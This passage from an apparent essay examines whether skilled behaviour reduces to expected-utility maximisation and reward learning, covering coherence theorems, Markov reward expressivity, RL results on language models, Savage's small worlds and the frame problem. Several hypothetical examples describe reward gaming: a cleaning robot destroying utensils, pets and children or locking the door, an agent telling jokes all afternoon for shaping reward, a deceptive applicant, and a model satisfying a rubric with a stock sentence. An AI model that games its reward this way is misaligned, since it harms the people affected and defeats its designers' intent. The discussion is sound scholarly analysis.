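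Defenders of coherence arguments answer that nobody had utilities of this kind in mind. The *Comment* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, likewise argues that there is a pressure towards goal-directedness, which she understands as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Training might create such a pressure. If engineers score a system by the fruit and money it holds at the end of the day, every lap of the circle lowers its score, and training will tend to remove the habit. This is a good reply for systems that people train on results, but it relies on a fact about training that doesn't follow from the theorem.

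Bales himself proposes restricting the utility functions we may attribute to an agent, for instance to simple ones. A stricter test is whether a function fitted to some of an agent's choices predicts the rest. The function that scores each past action 1 fails completely, because it assigns no values to actions not yet observed. The description "she wants the permit and she likes boats" does better, since it predicts that the café owner won't insult the official and might well mention the photograph on his desk. But it doesn't predict what she will say about the photograph, or that he will enjoy hearing it.

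### Preferences with gaps

Shah complains that an agent can always be described as maximising expected utility, but the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023, published under the initials EJT) that the description may not fit a capable agent. Writers on AI risk often cite theorems as proof that an agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another by its own preferences. According to Thornley, none of them proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about such strategies. The complete class theorem, from statistics, is about them, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

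Thornley doubts the completeness axiom. Suppose someone has no preference between two pots of ten dollars. If we add a dollar to one pot, she will prefer that one, so she was indifferent between them. Now suppose she has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If we add a dollar to the egg, she may still have no preference. In that case she was not indifferent, because if she had been, the extra dollar would have made her prefer the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, which completeness rules out. Having to pick one doesn't rule out a gap, because she can pick arbitrarily without being indifferent.

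Gaps in her preferences can also expose her to a money pump. She holds the egg and a dollar. A trader offers her the album for both, and she accepts, since she doesn't prefer what she has. He then offers the egg without the dollar for the album, and she accepts for the same reason. She has lost a dollar. But she could have refused either trade without going against her preferences, and she can protect herself with a policy of never choosing an option if she has already turned down one she strictly prefers to it. Under this policy, once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album.

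Thornley also argues that the policy never makes her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what trades are coming, and she can predict her later choices. Suppose she passes up A to reach a choice between B and C, and the policy forbids B because B is worse than A. The policy would harm her only if C were worse still. But then both B and C would be worse than A, and she would have foreseen this and not passed up A.

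Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book develops money pumps for all four axioms, has a version in which the agent's preferences do compel the loss. It assumes that the rationality of a choice depends only on the options still available to the agent, not on those she has already given up. That may be true of ideal rationality, but it is a weak prediction about machines, which can easily keep a record of what they have turned down.

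One reader replied to Thornley that completeness seems quite reasonable, and challenged him to describe a powerful and economically useful system that has incomplete preferences and isn't stupid. The challenge is fair, because Thornley shows that incomplete preferences needn't leave an agent worse off, but not that useful systems will have them. Bales suspects that the money-pump argument against incomplete preferences succeeds when the aim is only to model behaviour, though he doesn't argue for this.

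Shah's claim that every agent can be described as maximizing utility is compatible with Thornley's claim that some can't, because they count different things as outcomes. Thornley's outcomes are the egg and the album. If "the egg, after giving up the egg and a dollar" is a different outcome from "the egg", the collector's refusal does maximize a utility function, and a plausible one, since people mind ending up worse off through their own trades. So reduction as description is always true if outcomes can include anything about the past. If we fix the outcomes beforehand, it is false of some agents that nobody can exploit.

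### Goals that no simple reward expresses

Engineers who train a system by reward can use only a utility function that they can turn into a numerical reward at each step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton conjectured that this doesn't really limit them, because everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximizing the expected total of such rewards. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this "reward hypothesis" for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action.

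They imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learner, Bob, through rewards alone. A task can take three forms: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies (possibly with some left unranked), or a similar ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions. For each form, they prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

Suppose Alice runs a restaurant and Bob is a waiter who greets each guest at the door and then serves them at the table. He can be formal or familiar in either place. Alice doesn't mind which, as long as he treats the guest the same way throughout. Let the rewards at the door be *a* for formal and *b* for familiar, and those at the table *c* for formal and *d* for familiar. The totals are:

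| At the door | At the table | Total | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Formal | a + c | Yes |
| Familiar | Familiar | b + d | Yes |
| Formal | Familiar | a + d | No |
| Familiar | Formal | b + c | No |

The totals for the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the totals for the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy earns 10, the unacceptable ones earn 20 together, so at least one of them earns 10 or more. No choice of the four numbers therefore makes both consistent waiters better than both inconsistent ones. Abel and colleagues give the reverse case, in which the agent must act differently in two states. Their other example is the task of always moving in the same direction across a grid.

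Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, mostly in tiny environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some of the tasks were inexpressible, and the proportion of inexpressible tasks grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient algorithm that produces a suitable reward when one exists and reports when none does.

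Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries over histories, a history being everything the agent observes and does. If the preferences satisfy the four axioms, there is already a reward that works, which is the amount by which each step raises the utility of the history so far. But calculating it may require remembering the whole history. To get a Markov reward, they add a fifth axiom, which guarantees that

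u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here *t* is a first step, *h* is the history that follows it, r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. Putting the same first step in front of two histories can shrink the difference in value between them but can't reverse it. But Alice prefers formal service after a formal greeting and familiar service after a familiar one, so one of the greetings would have to reverse the difference, which requires a negative discount.

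Alice is still a utility maximizer, because her preferences can satisfy all four of the original axioms. But she can't reward Bob for each moment separately, without considering what happened earlier. One repair is to include his greeting in the description of the situation at the table, so that the reward there can depend on it. Much of conversation depends on earlier events in this way. A joke that people enjoy after good news may be cruel after bad news, so a reward for conversation has to take account of what people have already said.

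Another repair is to keep more than one score. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can characterize any set of deterministic policies, meaning policies that involve no chance. Two scores are enough for the waiter. The first adds 1 for formality at the door and subtracts 1 for formality at the table, and the second does the opposite. A consistent waiter gets zero on both, while an inconsistent one gets a negative score on one of them, so Alice can require that neither score fall below zero.

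Requirements like this can violate the original axioms, as Bowling and colleagues show for goals that maximize one quantity while keeping another within a limit. Suppose the café owner wants the highest expected profit from her application, but will not accept more than a 10 per cent chance of offending the official. A visit has an expected profit of 5 and a 10 per cent chance of offence. Arriving with a petition has an expected profit of 8 but a 20 per cent chance of offence, so she prefers the visit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether she uses her chosen approach or sends a harmless letter, which has an expected profit of 2. Choosing the visit gives her an expected profit of 3.5 and a 5 per cent chance of offence. Choosing the petition gives her 5 and a 10 per cent chance, which is within her limit, so she switches, which the independence axiom forbids. She could obey the axiom by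 counting offence as a fixed loss of profit instead of limiting its probability, but then she would have a different goal.

### Measuring coherence in language models

Bales mentions evidence that many animals nearly satisfy the axioms while humans violate them in various ways, and suggests that richer preferences may be harder to keep consistent. Researchers have since looked for coherence and incoherence in language models.

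Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, presented models with pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and made them choose which they preferred. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average utility and a spread. The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one with the fruit, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random answers. In larger models, the utilities of lotteries were also closer to the expected utilities of their outcomes.

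This is better evidence than Shah's construction could provide, because the researchers fixed the outcomes beforehand and the cycles could have appeared. But the models had to choose one option or the other, so a preferential gap would look much like indifference. To tell them apart, one would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the models then consistently chose it, as with the dollar and the egg. How the survey questions are presented also matters. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the cultural preferences models express are highly unstable when the presentation changes. And a model that ranks outcomes consistently on a questionnaire may still act on a different ranking, or on none, when carrying out a task.

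For *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran AI models repeatedly on the same problems and divided their error into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes. They defined incoherence as variance's share of the total error. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has an incoherence of zero, and one whose errors scatter evenly around the right answer has an incoherence of one. The tasks included science questions and software repairs, and most of the models were from 2025. The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models tended to be less incoherent than smaller ones on easy problems, but on hard problems they were often just as incoherent or more so.

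The two findings are compatible, since one concerns stated preferences between short descriptions and the other concerns long stretches of work. The second is closer to what we mean by skill, and it counts against the idea that more capable systems will automatically look more like maximisers of a fixed goal. But a system whose behaviour varies may still have a fixed goal. A negotiator who always wants the lowest price may open with flattery one day and a threat the next, and get very different prices. A repeated error also doesn't show that a system has a goal, because a model may make the same arithmetic mistake every time without pursuing anything.

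## Whether rewarding success is enough to produce skill

We can fit a utility function to a charming man's behaviour without learning how he became charming. If reduction as production is right, optimising a system for success is enough to make it charming. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and engineers adjust it to make the rewarded ones more likely.

### The reward-is-enough hypothesis

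The strongest statement of this claim is *Reward is enough* (2021), by the computer scientists David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton. According to *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), their hypothesis is that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve the single purpose of maximising the reward an agent gets from its surroundings. These abilities include perception, language, social intelligence, imitation and generalisation.

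Silver and his co-authors give the example of a squirrel hiding nuts, which *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) retells. To keep its hunger down, the squirrel needs perception to find the nuts, motor control to carry them, memory to find them again and some social intelligence about other squirrels. Another example is a kitchen robot whose only reward is cleanliness. To get the most reward, it must tell clean utensils from dirty ones, remember where things go, predict future mess from what people say, and encourage young children to make less mess. Silver and his co-authors conclude that behaviour which maximises cleanliness "must therefore yield all these abilities". They think even a reward as simple as one point for every round pebble would be enough, because the complexity comes from the environment. To collect as many pebbles as possible, an agent would eventually need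 to understand tides, persuade people to help and perhaps found a company.

This argument contains two claims. The first is that the abilities serve reward, so an agent that really did maximise cleanliness would have them. The second, which reduction as production needs, is that a learner that starts without them will acquire them if it is rewarded for cleanliness. The examples support only the first. A robot might learn to wipe the counters, get a fair amount of reward for it, and never try talking to a child. Sutton seems to accept the distinction. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview about the paper, he says that reward is enough "for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution". He means that reward specifies what a mind has to achieve, but somebody still has to find learning methods that achieve it.

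Even the first claim is open to doubt. *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) points out that a robot could maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets and the children. It could also lock the kitchen door, which takes hardly any social intelligence. Whether an ability serves a reward therefore depends on what else would earn that reward. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) complains that the thesis is so vague as to be almost meaningless, and that its supporters repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. This criticism is fair to the squirrel example, because for almost any ability we have already observed, we can name a reward that it serves. It applies less to the second claim, which researchers can test by training an agent.

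### When success is too rare

Suppose a program practises asking simulated officials for a permit, and its only reward is 1 point for a signature. Most of its remarks earn no immediate reward, so how can it learn which ones helped?

Sutton's answer is a value function, which is a learned prediction of future reward. After each step from a situation *s* to a situation *s′*, the program updates its prediction:

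V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + V(s′) − V(s)]

Here *r* is the reward for the step and α sets how fast the program learns. Suppose the program makes a joke and predicts a 0.3 chance of getting a signature. The official laughs and reaches for the form, and the program now predicts a 0.7 chance. It has received no reward yet, but with α at 0.5, the value of having made the joke rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Sutton compares this to the pleasure of winning a grant before any of the benefits have arrived.

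Value functions spread the credit for a success back over the steps that led to it, but they have no effect until there has been a success. If getting a signature takes twenty correct choices in a row, with five options each time, a program that chooses at random will get one about once in 95 trillion interviews. Until then every value stays at zero. Games like Go largely avoid this difficulty, because a program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, and one side wins every game. A defender can reply that rich environments also offer easy successes on the way to hard ones, as when a child gets a biscuit by pointing long before it can ask. If so, the skill depends partly on the order of the tasks and not only on the reward.

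Engineers often supply the easy successes themselves, by adding rewards for progress. This is reward shaping. If the program gets 0.1 points whenever the official smiles, it has something to learn from on the first day, but it may also learn to tell jokes all afternoon and never mention the permit. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a safe form of shaping in 1999. The designer gives each situation a score Φ for how promising it is, and pays the program the change in that score:

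bonus = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The program earns a point for a smile that raises the official's friendliness from 2 to 3 and loses a point for a frown that lowers it again, so going back and forth earns nothing. If every interview starts at the same friendliness score and friendliness always counts as zero at the end, the bonuses add up to the same total whatever the program does. They therefore don't change which policy is best, but they do speed up learning.

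*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes a cruder safeguard for search agents, language models that look things up before they answer. The reward is the answer's score, between 0 and 1, plus 0.25 times a measure of how far the agent got in retrieving the right material. A perfect answer therefore always earns a higher reward than a worthless one, but a middling answer can earn more than a slightly better one. For example, a score of 0.5 with full retrieval comes to 0.75, which beats a score of 0.6 with none. The training compares five attempts at the same question, and when all five answers score the same, only the retrieval bonus can favor one attempt over another.

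In both cases the designer already had to know something about the skill, either that friendly officials sign more forms or that good answers come from the right documents. Glukhov's main objection is that human intelligence enters the training from outside in this way, as when someone has to tell the kitchen robot what it must not do and show it what a spotless glass looks like. Vamplew and colleagues mention the possible reply that agents might build their own internal rewards. Animals have taste receptors that respond to particular nutrients, so they get immediate feedback on food whose benefits come much later. If a learner can invent such signals, shaping is a shortcut it could do without, but the hypothesis doesn't include an estimate of how long learning would then take.

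### Several values in one number

Vamplew and colleagues accept that reward could produce knowledge, imitation and basic language, but they object to representing reward as a single number. A speaker may want to persuade someone today and also keep that person's trust, and these aims can conflict. Silver and colleagues answer that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives.

Weighted sums leave out some good compromises, however. Suppose a pushy approach scores 10 for persuasion and 0 for trust, a deferential one scores 0 and 10, and a tactful one scores 4 and 4. If persuasion has weight *w* and trust has weight 1 − *w*, the three approaches earn 10*w*, 10 − 10*w* and 4. One of the first two always earns at least 5, so no choice of weights leads the learner to choose tact. A designer could instead reward the lower of the two scores, which gives 0, 0 and 4. This reward is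 still a single number, so the problem here is with adding the scores rather than with using a single number. But some goals can't be captured by any reward given step by step, as the example of Alice's waiter showed.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent which sees only the total will be slow to adapt when priorities change. If trust suddenly matters more than persuasion, an agent that has kept separate scores for the two can adjust almost at once. Sutton keeps the single number as his "null hypothesis" because he likes its simplicity, and he observes that people do trade off a good home life against a good career. Either way, an agent that learns from several scores is still learning from reward. The objection shows that an agent may learn tact poorly from a single total, but it does not refute a broader form of reduction as production.

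### What evolution did

Apart from game-playing programs, Sutton's favourite evidence that a simple goal can produce complexity is evolution, which is "all about reproduction" and has led to every kind of organism. Vamplew and colleagues reply that evolution and the animals it produces are different optimisers. Evolution selects only for reproductive fitness, but an animal is born with hunger, thirst, a need for company and much else, and may have no goal of reproducing.

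If squirrels inherit the urge to bury nuts, no squirrel had to learn to bury them through rewards. The hypothesis that reward is enough to produce skill can still hold if we treat the whole lineage as the learner and reproduction as its reward, but then the learning took hundreds of millions of years. The example shows that selection for one outcome can produce abilities nobody designed, but not that a single agent can learn them from reward quickly enough to be useful in engineering.

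### Imitation first

AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from the rules by playing itself, supports the hypothesis. Language models fit it less well, because they became fluent before they were rewarded for achieving anything. Engineers first train a model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people. This training gives the model the correct token, which is already in the text, whereas a reward only measures how well an attempt turned out.

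A defender could call each correct prediction a reward, but the model would then be rewarded for resembling what tactful people wrote, regardless of whether the tact worked on anyone. A better defence is that imitation can itself serve reward, and "Reward Is Enough" lists it among the abilities that do. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles, for example, would do well to copy successful collectors. This is plausible, but language models imitate people because engineers trained them to, not because the models found that imitation brought more reward.

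Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, in two main forms. In the older one, people compare pairs of answers, engineers train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, and the language model then learns to score well with this reward model. The standard objective includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model:

maximise E[R(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

R(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer *y* to prompt *x*, π is the model being trained, π_ref is the reference model, KL measures how much the probabilities of π and π_ref differ, and β sets the size of the penalty for that difference. With a large β, the model stays close to what it had already learned, much of it by imitation.

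The newer form replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A program compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or runs a piece of code against tests, and gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. Because nobody has to judge the answers, a model can practise on thousands of problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) notes that reliable rules of this sort are hard to write outside fields like mathematics, and that a nearly right answer gets the same score as nonsense.

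Tact is hard to check. Suppose a manager must tell a colleague that his report is full of mistakes. A good message depends on how he took the last one and on who else will read it. Its effect may not appear for weeks, and even then two sensible judges could disagree about it. Some social outcomes are easy to check, such as whether an applicant got her permit signed. But if we reward the signature alone, we reward an applicant who invented a sick child as much as one who got it through honest talk about boats.

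Originality is a further problem because each answer is scored separately, but whether it is original depends on what the other answers are like. If two jokes would earn the same reward, a program that always tells the first does as well as one that varies them. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) observes that training for high average reward can lead a model to put most of its probability on single outputs. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model used an average of 15.6 different openings in 16 answers to a maths problem before reinforcement learning, and 3.2 afterwards. Rewarding novelty itself, as in novelty search, changes the reward and has its own difficulties.

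### New abilities or better odds

If imitation comes first, reinforcement learning might only make a model better at using abilities it already has. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

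Suppose a test has two problems, and the original model solves each on 2 per cent of its attempts. After training, it solves the first on 90 per cent of attempts but never solves the second. The trained model's average success rate on a single attempt is therefore 45 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the original. Over 128 attempts, however, the original model has about a 92 per cent chance of solving each problem, while the trained model can still solve only the first.

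Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models solved more problems than the original models when each had a single attempt, but fewer when each had tens or hundreds. On one set of maths problems, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more before training than after, given 128 attempts at each problem. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. When Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it solved in a school-maths set, they found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They also found that distillation, a form of imitation in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

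Later work partly supports this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 school-maths problems that a small model got wrong before training and right after it. The untrained model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts. Much of the benefit of short training was better formatting of answers. But after another 2,000 steps of training, accuracy rose from 30 to 41 per cent even when marking was lenient about format, so some of the gain was in the reasoning.

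Zhang and colleagues studied where in an answer the gain from reinforcement learning arises. The training had raised a small model's success on 120 competition problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They let the original model write, and substituted the trained model's choice only where the two models' preferred next tokens differed, at about 4 per cent of positions. This mixture scored 18.4 per cent, which is 90.5 per cent of the gain. Making the original model begin with the word "Alright" alone raised its score to 13.2 per cent. But a sampling method that favours the answers the original model already finds likely gave no consistent improvement on these problems. Making the original model commit to its own preferred token where the two models disagreed raised its score to only 14.7 per cent.

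So training had taught the model which choices to make at a small number of points. These were only 4 per cent of the tokens but account for more than 4 per cent of the skill, because everything after each choice depends on it, and the mixture's answers were nearly twice as long as the original model's. Ryle's stupid chess player also knew every maxim and lacked only the ability to pick the right one in time. A candidate who gives a warm answer once in 64 tries is not good at interviews, since he gets one try. If practice makes him warm nine times out of ten, he has gained a skill, even if he might have said every one of those sentences before. "Sharpening" is therefore a misleading word for what may be most of what we mean by becoming skilled. It fits the search for new ideas, where one success in a thousand attempts can be enough and a narrower range is a real loss.

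Reinforcement learning has also worked where the original model showed no success to build on. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports on a family of puzzles, with 742 for training and 100 for testing, that a model never solved even with 128 attempts at each. Its 12,800 failures on the test puzzles put its average chance of success below about 1 in 4,000. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them. Reward can therefore lead a model to solutions it would practically never have found by sampling, though here the researchers helped by choosing the stages. Yue and colleagues don't rule out such gains, and they call for better exploration and longer interaction with an environment. All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, which is small next to the leading commercial systems, and the balance between old and new abilities may differ in those.

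### From mathematics to conversation

If practice on checkable problems also made models better at conversation, it would matter less that nobody can check tact. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does by training copies of one model with the same learning algorithm on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. The last two columns below are win rates against another model's answers to open-ended requests, as judged by a third model.

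| Training | Maths | Code | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths prompts, answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths prompts, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on maths improved the model's conversation considerably, but the gains levelled off well below what it reached by training on conversation. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many prompts with checkable answers did no better, scoring 30.3 and 65.0. Training on chat improved maths and code about as much as training on maths did, except on the hardest competition problems, where training with checked answers did slightly better.

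The largest gains in conversation required both the reward model and the chat prompts. On maths prompts, replacing the answer check with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.6 on Arena-Hard. The reward model was trained on a large collection of human preferences, so it substitutes for human judges by predicting what they would prefer. The experiment shows that a model can learn to write answers that the reward model scores highly. It doesn't show whether people would find the model more tactful, because the benchmark judge was also a language model and may favour the same kinds of answers as the reward model. Models with this training wrote longer answers, which judges often prefer, but the gap remained when the scoring discounted length and formatting, at 77.0 against 62.8 on Arena-Hard.

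Other substitutes have similar problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* uses the model itself to judge how well its answer agrees with a reference answer. This allows partial credit, but there is no reference answer to a colleague's bad news. A rubric, which lists points for a grading model to check, doesn't need a reference. But if one point is "acknowledges the other person's feelings", a model can satisfy it with the same stock sentence every time, and people will soon stop believing that sentence. Someone who understood tact would then have to rewrite the rubric.

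### Reward without human text

None of these studies tests the hypothesis in its original form, because every model in them had learned from human text before it got any reward. Their results therefore can't show whether reward alone would produce conversation in a rich enough environment. They support the narrower claim that reward makes a system much more skilled when it already does the right thing occasionally, or when someone arranges the tasks so that it soon will.

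In a 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton wrote that the knowledge extracted from human data in mathematics, coding and science is "rapidly approaching a limit", and proposed agents that learn from their own experience (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*). Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed investment ever in Europe (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). The money shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that the idea is right.

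Conversation will be hard to learn this way. A hundred thousand practice interviews of twenty minutes each would take a human official almost four years of nonstop work, and a program that had never encountered human language would begin by making noises that no official could reward. Engineers could speed up the process by using language models as the officials, but those models learned to talk from human text, so the program would be learning from that text indirectly.

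## Deciding what the problem is

Before a program can practise on simulated officials, an engineer has to decide which officials it will meet, what it may say to them and what counts as success. The café owner did similar work when she reduced her situation to a letter, a visit, two probabilities and a 10. Expected utility can rank her acts once somebody has listed them, their outcomes and the state space, which is the set of ways the world might be that the model considers. If much of her skill goes into making that list, a theory of how to choose from it omits that skill.

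### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, shows what such a list looks like through the example of an omelette. A man comes home to find that his wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he offers to finish the job. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside the bowl. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage gives no numbers, but suppose the egg is rotten with probability 0.2 and the man values the outcomes like this:

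| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | Six-egg omelette: 10 | No omelette: 0 | 8.0 |
| Break into saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 9 | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 7 | 8.6 |
| Throw away | Five-egg omelette, good egg wasted: 7 | Five-egg omelette: 8 | 7.2 |

He should use the saucer. But Savage adds that the man might not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette. He then needs four states instead of two, because the egg may be good or rotten and a rotten egg may or may not spoil the rest. Suppose he thinks a rotten egg is as likely to spoil the omelette as not, and an unspoiled omelette with a rotten egg in it would be worth 8. Breaking the egg into the bowl is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 8 = 8.8, while the saucer is still worth 8.6. The best act has changed, even though his tastes and the probability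 that the egg is rotten are the same as before.

The smaller table would have given the same answer if he had written 4 instead of 0 for the rotten egg in the bowl, since 4 is the average of 0 and 8. But to arrive at 4 he would have had to think of the distinction that the table leaves out. Savage uses another example to show that an outcome a small model treats as certain is a gamble in a larger one. A man called Jones is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. The convertible is worth more if he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and either car is a mistake if someone in his family falls ill and he needs the money.

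Savage also shows that someone's choices can satisfy his axioms within a small model and still give a false picture of the chooser. Suppose Jones can bet on whether the summer will be hot, and wins the convertible if he is right and nothing if he is wrong. He gives a hot summer a probability of 0.5. The car is worth 4 to him in a hot summer and 2 in a cool one, or 3 on average. The probability that his bets seem to reveal is then

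Q(hot) = P(hot) × (value of the car if hot) ÷ (average value of the car) = 0.5 × 4 ÷ 3 = 2/3

This is because Jones would be equally happy with a lottery ticket that had a two-thirds chance of winning the car. An observer who models the car as a fixed prize will conclude that Jones expects a hot summer, and may never find an inconsistency in his bets that reveals the mistake. So a utility function can fit someone's behaviour perfectly and still misrepresent their beliefs.

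In practice, we can't avoid the problem by making a list that leaves nothing out. Savage considers taking the entire history of the universe as the state, but objects that this is too vague to use. Even a modest list soon becomes unmanageable. Ten yes-or-no facts about an official make 1,024 possible states, and if the café owner could do three things in each, she would have more than 10^488 policies to compare. Savage's theory follows the proverb "Look before you leap" rather than "You can cross that bridge when you come to it", but he calls it "utterly ridiculous" to plan a whole life this way, and says that nobody could do it even for a picnic or a game of chess. AIXI's list of all computer programs is precise, but nobody can run AIXI.

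*Making decisions in large worlds* defines a world as small if it is always feasible to look before you leap, and large if there are some bridges you can't cross before you come to them. Savage thought that people cope with large worlds by reducing them to small ones, where his theory of rational choice applies. He could not say how they should do this, and believed that it may be a matter of judgment and experience, for which there may be no complete set of principles. So by his own account, applying his theory to a large world requires a skill that the theory doesn't describe.

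### How large to make the list

The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski think that intelligence enters decision theory through this skill. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they suggest that intelligence is, broadly, a general ability to specify a realistic state space. Someone who lists too few possible states is certain of things she has no good reason to believe, and if she lists too many, she throws away information she could have used. Dominitz and Manski deny that calculating quickly makes a machine intelligent, since an abacus also helps people calculate.

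Their example is election polling. In May 2024, 54.4 per cent of the people who answered a set of US polls supported Donald Trump, but only about 1.3 per cent of those approached had answered. If none of the people who didn't answer supported him, his true support was 0.7 per cent, and if all of them did, it was 99.4 per cent. A larger poll with the same response rate would hardly narrow this range. Pollsters get a single figure by assuming that people who don't answer support each candidate at the same rate as similar people who do.

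Suppose a gambler can bet that more than half the population supports Trump, winning 10 if she is right and losing 10 otherwise, and suppose she chooses the act whose worst result is least bad. If she assumes that the majority who didn't answer a poll support him at the same rate as those who did, the only state she considers is 54.4 per cent support, so she bets. If she allows the two groups to differ by up to 3 percentage points, his support lies between 51.4 and 57.4 per cent, and she still bets. If she allows 10 points, it lies between 44.5 and 64.3 per cent, and she declines. The poll is the same in all three cases, and her choice changes only because she allows a larger difference between the two groups.

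Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current machine learning will do this better than people. The published methods they found mostly fill gaps in data by assuming that the missing values resemble the observed ones, and none used a weaker assumption that leaves a range of possible values. They allow that a later system might do better in a way nobody can yet imagine. But their evidence concerns methods for repairing datasets, and to test a language model we would want to give it the poll and ask what could be wrong with it. People don't do this especially well either, since the pollsters make the same assumption as the machines. Dominitz and Manski also concede that "realistic" is a vague word. They can recommend trying weaker and stronger assumptions to see what follows from each, but they have no rule for when to stop or for thinking of a possibility nobody has listed.

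### The frame problem

In 1969, the early AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes met a related difficulty in logic when they tried to describe actions in a formal language, so that a program could infer what would happen if it performed them. Suppose a program is given the facts that a cup is on the table, that the wall is blue, and that carrying the cup to the kitchen changes where the cup is. It doesn't follow logically that the wall will still be blue afterward. The programmer can add a statement that carrying the cup doesn't change the wall's color, but with 100 actions and 1,000 facts she may need close to 100,000 such statements. This is the original frame problem. Logicians have since largely solved this version by finding compact ways to state that an action changes only what its description mentions.

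Philosophers took the name "frame problem" for a wider problem, which is how anyone knows what to take into account. In a 1984 story by Daniel Dennett, a robot has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon that the battery is on, but the bomb is on the same wagon and comes out too. The designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its plans. The bomb goes off while it is still reasoning, just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They teach a third robot to tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, and it sits outside the room identifying thousands of irrelevant consequences so that it can ignore them.

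The third robot fails because it has to examine each fact before dismissing it. The café owner noticed the photograph of a boat on the official's desk without first considering and rejecting the stapler, the lamp and the carpet as topics. The robot's difficulty is the problem of relevance, and anyone who describes her skill as reasoning from goals to means has to explain how she avoids examining every fact.

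### Whether algorithms live in small worlds

The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger believes that no algorithm can avoid it. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, starts from seven features of general intelligence that he takes from Herbert Roitblat: reasoning, problem solving, learning, using common sense, setting and adjusting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguous and ill-defined situations, and creating new representations of what one knows. He says that only reasoning, problem solving and some learning (the kind that deals in explicit statements) can be formalised, and that algorithms can't deal with the rest. His argument has four premises:

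- An algorithm's world consists of its code, its formatted data and the machine it runs on. Every problem in that world already has a starting point, a target and a finite search space, meaning a set of candidate solutions to look through.
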